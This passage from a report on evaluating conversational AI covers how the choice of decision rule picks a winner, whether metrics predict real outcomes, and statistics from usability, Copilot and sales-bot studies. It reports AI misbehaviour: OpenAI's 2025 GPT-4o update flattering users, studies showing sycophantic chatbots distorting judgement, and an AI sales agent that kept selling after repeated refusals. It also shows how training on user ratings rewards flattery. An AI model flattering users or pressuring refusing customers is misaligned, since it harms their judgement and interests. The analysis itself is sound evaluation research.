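A third approach is to set minimum levels for the measures that matter most, then choose the bot that does best on the other measures from those that pass. A bank might require a customer service bot to resolve at least 85% of requests correctly, then choose the one with the fewest repairs from the bots that do. This prevents politeness or speed from making up for too many wrong answers. The bank could base the minimum on how well its current bot or staff handle the same requests.

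The choice of rule can decide the winner. The table applies six rules to the two train-timetable agents.

| Rule | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest task success | A | Mean kappa of 0.83 against 0.66 |
| Highest PARADISE score | B | 0.44 against −0.44 |
| Weighted score in which success counts three times as much as repairs | A | A wins whenever success counts at least 2.8 times as much |
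| Fewest utterances per fully successful conversation | B | 55.5 against 66 |
| Mean kappa of at least 0.8, then fewest repairs | A | B misses the minimum |
| Mean kappa of at least 0.6, then fewest repairs | B | Both pass, and B needs fewer repairs |

Agent A leads by 0.485 standard deviations on success and agent B leads by 1.38 on repairs, so A wins only if success counts more than 1.38 ÷ 0.485 ≈ 2.8 times as much as repairs. The fitted equation gives success about half the weight of repairs. The last two rules differ only in their minimum (0.8 or 0.6). Someone who has seen the results can easily find a respectable rule that favours either agent, so evaluators should write down the rule, including any minimum, before collecting data.

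Minimum levels also have to allow for chance. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) sets out a rule for experiments in which some users get a new version and others keep the old one. The company releases the new version only if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric (one that the change must not harm) is significantly non-inferior. "Non-inferior" means the data rule out a decline larger than a margin chosen in advance, such as two percentage points. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a very small experiment would nearly always give that result.

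Suppose agent A is in use, B is the proposed replacement, and kappa is a guardrail. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead in mean kappa runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, so we can't rule out a serious loss of accuracy from switching to B, and A stays. If instead B is in use and repairs are a guardrail, B stays because A needs far more repairs. It is reasonable for the rule to keep whichever agent the company already has when the test had only 16 users, and the remedy is to test more people.

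Each extra guardrail raises the chance of blocking a harmless change by accident. If such a change has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it passes all five only 59% of the time. A few guardrails, each with enough data behind it, are better than a long list.

OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, shows what can happen without a firm minimum. The updated model flattered users excessively, yet OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried it in live tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later withdrew the update and, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem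 on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, decided that problems with a model's behaviour would block future releases.

User approval was a poor tie-breaker in this case because, as OpenAI acknowledges, user feedback can favour agreeable answers. But a minimum level alone would not have caught the problem, because OpenAI's release checks did not test for flattery.

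## Testing whether the measures are valid

PARADISE fits its weights to users' satisfaction ratings, and the GPT-4o update showed that users can approve of a change that makes a bot worse. Evaluators therefore need to test each measure's criterion validity, and many companies already have the records they need to do this.

### A procedure in five steps

1. Name the outcome that matters, and write it down before looking at any scores.
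2. Collect the outcome from a source that doesn't depend on the measures.
3. Correlate each measure with the outcome separately.
4. Repeat the comparison while holding constant anything that could affect both.
5. Check the result on conversations that played no part in the earlier steps.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, recommend much the same routine, and add that evaluators should then adjust the weights to fit the outcome. They point out that this is standard practice in developing psychological tests but rare in evaluating conversational systems.

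The right outcome depends on what the bot is for.

| Bot | Possible outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service bot | The customer doesn't get in touch about the same problem within a week | Phone, email and chat records |
| Coding assistant | The code is still in use a month later, and nobody has traced a bug to it | Repository and bug reports |
| Sales bot | The customer buys something and keeps it | Payment records, after the refund period |
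| Proactive reminder bot | The user finishes the task on time more often than on occasions when the bot stayed silent | Calendar or task list |

The outcome should be recorded at a different time from the measure. If one survey asks customers how satisfied they are and whether the bot solved their problem, customers in a good mood may answer both questions favorably, and the answers will correlate even if neither reflects what happened. The people or LLM judges who score the conversations should not know the outcome. If a transcript ends with the customer agreeing to pay, the evaluator should cut it off before that point.

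Small samples can't settle much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the 5% level, an evaluator needs roughly

n = (2.8 ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 conversations, 0.3 takes 85, 0.2 takes 194 and 0.1 takes 782. Most correlations in this section are below 0.5.

Suppose an evaluator finds that conversations with many repairs often end without a solution. Difficult requests could cause both the repairs and the failures, as in the following invented example.

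| | Few repairs | Many repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests solved | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hard requests solved | 5 of 10 (50%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| All requests solved | 86 of 100 (86%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |

Among all 200 conversations, the success rate is 32 points lower when there are many repairs. Among only the easy requests, or only the hard ones, the success rate is the same with many repairs as with few. The repair count is still useful for finding conversations that probably failed. But reducing repairs would not help the bot solve more requests, and a bot that received more hard requests would look worse for that reason alone. When several factors like request difficulty matter, the evaluator can include them all in one regression with the measure.

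For the last step, conversations from a later month with different users are better than a random part of the same data set aside for testing, and they also show whether the relationship holds when people's requests change.

### Correlations between time, errors and satisfaction

Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000), in *Measuring usability*, had 87 people solve 20 tasks that involved looking up information about programming problems. The correlation between how long people took and how good their solutions were was negligible. An evaluator who measures only the easiest of time, errors and satisfaction may therefore miss differences in the other two.

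A larger analysis, *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007), came to a similar conclusion. Hornbæk and Law requested raw data from 386 studies and received 73 usable sets. They scored every measure so that higher meant better. Effectiveness measures such as accuracy correlated at 0.25 with efficiency measures such as speed. Satisfaction correlated at 0.20 with efficiency and at 0.16 with effectiveness. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure explains in another, so efficiency explained about 4% of the variation in satisfaction.

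Hornbæk and Law also found that people's perceptions of something generally did not correlate with objective measures of it. For example, developers in METR's study believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

*Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009) found much stronger relationships in data from 90 usability tests of products such as printers, websites and accounting software, with 2,286 users. Correlations among time, errors, task completion and satisfaction with each task ranged in size from 0.44 to 0.60, but satisfaction ratings for the whole test were only weakly related to performance.

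| Each user's average | Satisfaction asked after each task | Satisfaction asked after the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Time | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| Errors | −0.45 | −0.16 |

The columns come from partly different tests, but the gap is large enough to matter. Someone who rates a task right after doing it has that task in mind, while a rating at the end of a session also reflects the product's appearance, the last task and the user's general mood. Evaluators who want to use satisfaction ratings as evidence of performance should therefore ask about each task as well as the whole conversation.

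The correlation also depends on how the analyst averages the data. When Sauro and Lewis correlated errors with time separately for each task, they got 0.47. When they averaged each task over all its users and then compared tasks, they got 0.80. Averaging removes the differences between people, and a hard task is slow and error-prone for nearly everyone. An evaluator looking for the bot's worst tasks can rely on the higher figure, but it is little help in identifying which users had trouble. Reports should state which calculation they used.

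This explains part of the disagreement, since Hornbæk and Law used the least averaged data they had. The tasks also differed. Sauro and Lewis's were mostly short, with a clear end, such as submitting an expense report, while Hornbæk and Law's included drawing up privacy rules and writing essays. However, Hornbæk and Law found that task complexity made no difference to the correlations, and that more complex measures weakened them. Neither data set is about conversational bots, so the figures are only a rough guide.

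The debate is partly about what usability is. *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability*, a later essay, distinguishes a single underlying quality, whose signs should all move together, from one made up of parts that can be independent. Evaluators don't have to choose between these views. Two measures that barely correlate give different information, so neither can replace the other. Winter and Hinely (2011), in *Examining Correlations in Usability Data to Effectivize Usability Testing*, conclude that no single metric can measure usability, but that task times may show where to look for problems.

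### Logs against users' judgements

Conversation logs have the same limits. Möller's *Parameters for Quantifying the Interaction with Spoken Dialogue Telephone Services* collects the quantities that researchers had extracted from logs over 15 years, such as dialogue length, response delay and correction rate, to create a standard list for telephone services. But the first test used data from a laboratory experiment in which 24 people controlled lamps, blinds and a video recorder by voice.

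Each person had three conversations and answered a 37-statement questionnaire after each one, and annotators extracted 64 quantities from each conversation. The highest correlations between these quantities and the questionnaire answers were around 0.6, and no quantity correlated with overall quality at more than 0.42. These figures are probably too high, because comparing 64 quantities with 37 judgements gives 2,368 correlations, and with 72 independent conversations the largest would be about 0.4 by chance.

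Users' estimates of how long a conversation took were also hardly related to the length recorded in the log, and their judgments of whether they had succeeded were hardly related to the annotators' judgments.

Combining several quantities in a PARADISE-style model worked better, and the model did best when it included the users' own judgement of task success. It explained 41% of the variance in overall quality with that judgement and 25% with the annotators' record of success instead. Möller concludes that even the best model, which explained about 45%, is not accurate enough to replace asking users.

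### Copilot and health-privacy requirements

These studies mostly compare measures with one another or with users' opinions. The 2026 study of GitHub Copilot by Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues also had an answer key. They hired 49 programmers to use Copilot to check iTrust, a health-records system built for research, against 148 requirements drawn from HIPAA, the US law that protects health information. The requirements were vague. One, for example, was to ensure the integrity of patients' electronic data.

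For each requirement, the programmers rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed with Copilot's verdict, its reasoning and the code it pointed to. Two experts had worked out answers separately and then settled their differences by discussion.

| Part of Copilot's answer | Programmers' mean agreement, out of 4 | Match with the experts, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| How well the code meets the requirement | 3.27 | 0.381 |
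| Reasoning | 3.31 | 0.520 |
| Location of the relevant code | 3.34 | 0.203 |

The programmers agreed most with the part that matched the experts least. In one case, the requirement was to have a procedure for creating passwords. Copilot cited the code for resetting a password, and the programmer strongly agreed.

Among the scores on the right, the one for reasoning measures how similar two texts are, so 0.520 doesn't mean that about half the reasoning was right. The other two are F1 scores. For code location, the researchers report a precision of 0.151 and a recall of 0.142. An F1 calculated from these, or averaged over the same requirements, can't exceed 0.15, so either the reported 0.203 covers a different set of requirements or one of the figures is wrong. Accuracy in locating code is low in either case.

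Programmers' average agreement with Copilot's answers was high while the answers' average accuracy was low, which shows that they trusted Copilot too much. These averages don't show whether the ratings differed between right and wrong answers. If programmers gave right answers 3.5 and wrong ones 3.1 on average, for example, the ratings would still help to find mistakes. Finding out requires comparing the rating of each answer with the expert's verdict on it.

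### Whether being right affected satisfaction

The programmers also filled in a satisfaction survey, and the researchers fitted a PARADISE model to it. They started with 21 candidate predictors and 32 conversations, and backward elimination left three:

satisfaction = −0.58 × N(words per reply) − 0.49 × N(information-giving turns) + 0.42 × N(proactive interactions)

N is again the standard score. Because task success had dropped out, Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depended on these three things and not on correctness.

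That conclusion is stronger than the data support. On average, 21 predictors made of random numbers would explain about 68% (21/31) of the variance in 32 conversations. The full model explained only slightly more, 73%. With so many candidates, some predictors will also look significant by chance, and the p-values of the predictors that were kept are not adjusted for the selection.

Task success was the last predictor removed from the model, with p = 0.134. The model explained 42% of the variance with task success and about 37% without it, as calculated from the published p-value. The remaining weights have standard errors of about 0.17. If the standard error for task success was similar, its true weight would have to be nearly 0.5 to reach significance in four out of five such studies. A real effect half that size would usually go undetected.

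It is also unclear what "task success" measured. Its values ran from 0.55 to 1.80, but the kappa in the PARADISE formula can't exceed 1, so task success must have been some other quantity.

They may still be right. Actual success did not predict satisfaction with the TOOT train-timetable service either, and in Möller's experiment the user's opinion of success was the better predictor. Those studies are firmer evidence than this model, because 32 conversations were too few to find a moderate effect.

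The effect of information-giving turns may only mean that people in longer conversations were less satisfied, since the label applied to 370 of the 406 turns and correlated at 0.98 with the number of turns. This explanation is simpler than the researchers' interpretation, which is that people dislike having information dumped on them.

### What "proactive interaction" means in the Copilot study

The positive weight for proactive interactions is not evidence that people like unrequested messages. The label comes from *MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for language models, where it means a follow-up question or comment that responds to what the user has just said and is intended to keep the user interested. A bot that remarks on the user's last message and asks whether to look at a related file would qualify. In this report's terms, that is a reactive bot with good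 conversational habits, because the user has already started the exchange.

The finding is also fragile. Only 36 turns had the label, and 12 of them came from a single conversation. Conversations averaged about one such turn, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so this one was five standard deviations above the average. If it was among the 32, it could have largely determined the weight. Refitting the model without it would be an easy check.

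### Sales conversations and purchases

The matchmaking study used a more objective outcome, whether the customer paid. Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese platform where parents look for partners for their adult children, and consultants sell them a premium service for 469 to 1,688 yuan. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, read 60 conversations between human consultants and customers and scored each one from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. According to company records, the customer bought the service in 25 of them.

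| Quality | Correlation with purchase |
|---|---|
| Need elicitation (finding out what the customer wants) | 0.368 |
| Pacing (judging when to press on and when to pause) | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 0.178 |
| Product accuracy | 0.156 |
| Handling of objections | 0.143 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 |
| Memory of earlier messages | 0.018 |
| Total, with weights from 5% to 20% | 0.272 |
| Total, with equal weights | 0.230 |

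Testing seven qualities makes a false positive more likely, so the researchers multiplied each p-value by seven. After this correction, only need elicitation and pacing remained significant. Both totals did worse than either of these two alone because they also include qualities that have little to do with buying. An unweighted total was not significant (p = 0.078).

The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. With 60 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.57 for need elicitation and from 0.02 to 0.49 for the weighted total, and Chen and colleagues did not test the difference between them. For memory, the interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.27. The researchers think memory doesn't matter in this setting, but a larger sample could show a modest link with purchases.

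To check whether conversation length explained the results, they added the number of messages to a regression. After this adjustment, each additional point for pacing multiplied the odds of a purchase by 3.18, up from 2.71, so length was not the reason. They could not adjust for how much the customer wanted to buy at the start. A parent who already wants to buy rarely objects, which makes any consultant look well paced. The judge also scored conversations after they had ended, and may have given higher scores when the text suggested a sale was likely.

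The correlations also depend on how many buyers the sample contains. Buyers made up 42% of the sample but only 0.5% of the 59,316 conversations in the logs. Including extra buyers is sensible when purchases are so rare, but it raises the correlation:

r = d ÷ √(d² + 1 ÷ (p(1 − p)))

Here d is the difference in score between buyers and non-buyers, in standard deviations, and p is the share of buyers. For need elicitation, d is 0.74. The formula gives r = 0.34, close to the published figure, when 42% are buyers, but only 0.05 when 0.5% are. The score distinguishes the two groups equally well in both cases, but it would be nearly useless for predicting whether an ordinary conversation will end in a purchase.

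### The pilot that pointed the other way

An earlier pilot with 14 conversations had suggested that better conversations led to fewer sales. Conversations without a sale averaged 2.70 for quality, while those with a sale averaged 2.48.

The pilot mixed human consultants with an AI agent. Humans handled all three conversations that ended in a sale, and the AI handled ten of the eleven that did not. The AI scored much higher for memory (3.70 against 2.60) and somewhat higher for empathy and need elicitation, which raised the average of the group without sales. Comparing conversations with and without sales therefore mostly meant comparing humans with the AI. That comparison was also unfair, because the researchers had picked the human conversations from completed sales and the AI ones for high engagement.

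Analysing the two kinds of agent separately would normally solve this, but none of the AI's conversations ended in a sale, so a correlation with sales could not be calculated for the AI. The researchers needed new data, and in the 60 human conversations the total correlated positively with sales. The reversal also shows that 14 conversations can prove little. In the pilot, the total correlated at 0.355 with how far the customer's trust had progressed, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.75, which includes zero.

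The AI's failure to sell may have had more to do with pacing than with the quality of its individual replies. Chen and colleagues stopped successful human conversations at 50 points and had the AI write the next message. Compared with the consultant's real message, the AI's won 19 times, lost 19 times and tied 12 times. But in six of the ten complete AI conversations, the AI kept selling after the customer had refused at least three times, which an evaluation of single replies would have missed.

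### Why the improved weights need new data

Chen and colleagues used the pilot to design better weights, giving pacing 40% of the total and memory nothing. With these weights, the total's correlation with the outcome was 0.607 in the pilot but 0.351 in the 60 new conversations. Such a drop is normal, because weights chosen to fit one set of data also fit chance patterns that don't recur in new data.

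The new weights produce a correlation of 0.351, which is better than the original weights' 0.272 but no better than pacing alone (0.354) and slightly worse than need elicitation alone (0.368). They give need elicitation only 10% because the pilot showed little sign that it mattered. Increasing its share is the obvious remedy, but weights adjusted to these 60 conversations would need to be tested again on other conversations.

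The researchers also compared six sets of weights on the same 60 conversations, which favours whichever set happens to fit those conversations. To reduce this problem, they split the conversations into four groups by date, fitted weights to three groups and tested them on the fourth, repeating this until each group had been tested. Scores using the fitted weights had an average correlation of 0.294 with purchases, compared with 0.179 for equal weights, and did better in three of the four tests. But each test had only 15 conversations, and the results varied widely (the standard deviation was 0.39). The researchers recommend fixing the weights in advance and testing them on at least 200 later conversations. These should include conversations held by an AI, since the correlations so far come only from conversations held by humans.

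A purchase is not necessarily good for the customer either. In half of a set of successful conversations, the researchers saw customers lose trust after paying, and refunds often came up. Some buyers were elderly parents who bought impulsively late at night. A measure that predicts first purchases could steer a bot towards pressuring customers, which is a reason to test measures against purchases that customers don't return.

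### When a measure becomes a training target

A measure that predicts the outcome well can stop doing so once someone trains a bot to score highly on it. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against optimising an agent with their satisfaction equation, because that would make wrong answers more convincing without making them rarer. Under the equation, cutting 50 words from the average reply would add about one point to a survey total that averages 31, even if the answers were no better.

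Suppose users rate correct replies 0.3 points higher than wrong ones, and flattering replies 0.4 points higher than plain ones. The ratings have some validity, because correct replies score higher. Initially, 70% of the bot's replies are correct and 20% flatter the user. A developer then trains the bot to get higher ratings. Raising the share of correct replies to 90% would add only 0.06 points, while flattering every user would add 0.32. If the flattery also lowers the share of correct replies to 65%, the average rating still rises by about 0.3 points, so the ratings don't show that the bot has become less accurate.

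OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o describes a similar process. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

People can rate flattery highly even when it harms their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Flattering replies made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people rated these replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

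Rathje, Ye and colleagues found the same preference in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, also from 2025, in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them, and considered the agreeable ones unbiased, although talking to these chatbots made participants' views more extreme.

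Adding more survey questions would probably not help, because in these experiments quality ratings, trust and willingness to return were all higher for the flattering bot. Sessions per week could rise for the same reason. The evaluator needs at least one measure that users' approval can't influence, such as an expert's check of a random sample of answers, and should keep that measure out of training. The evaluator should also recalculate the correlations after each round of training, since the old ones come from a bot that had not yet learned to raise its scores.

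The matchmaking company compared two new versions of its AI agent. The one with the better pacing score (2.84 against 2.70) failed a safety test of whether it recognised a customer's gentle refusal, so the company approved the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a higher pacing score may not lead to more sales, and that finding out would take a randomised trial with purchases as the outcome.
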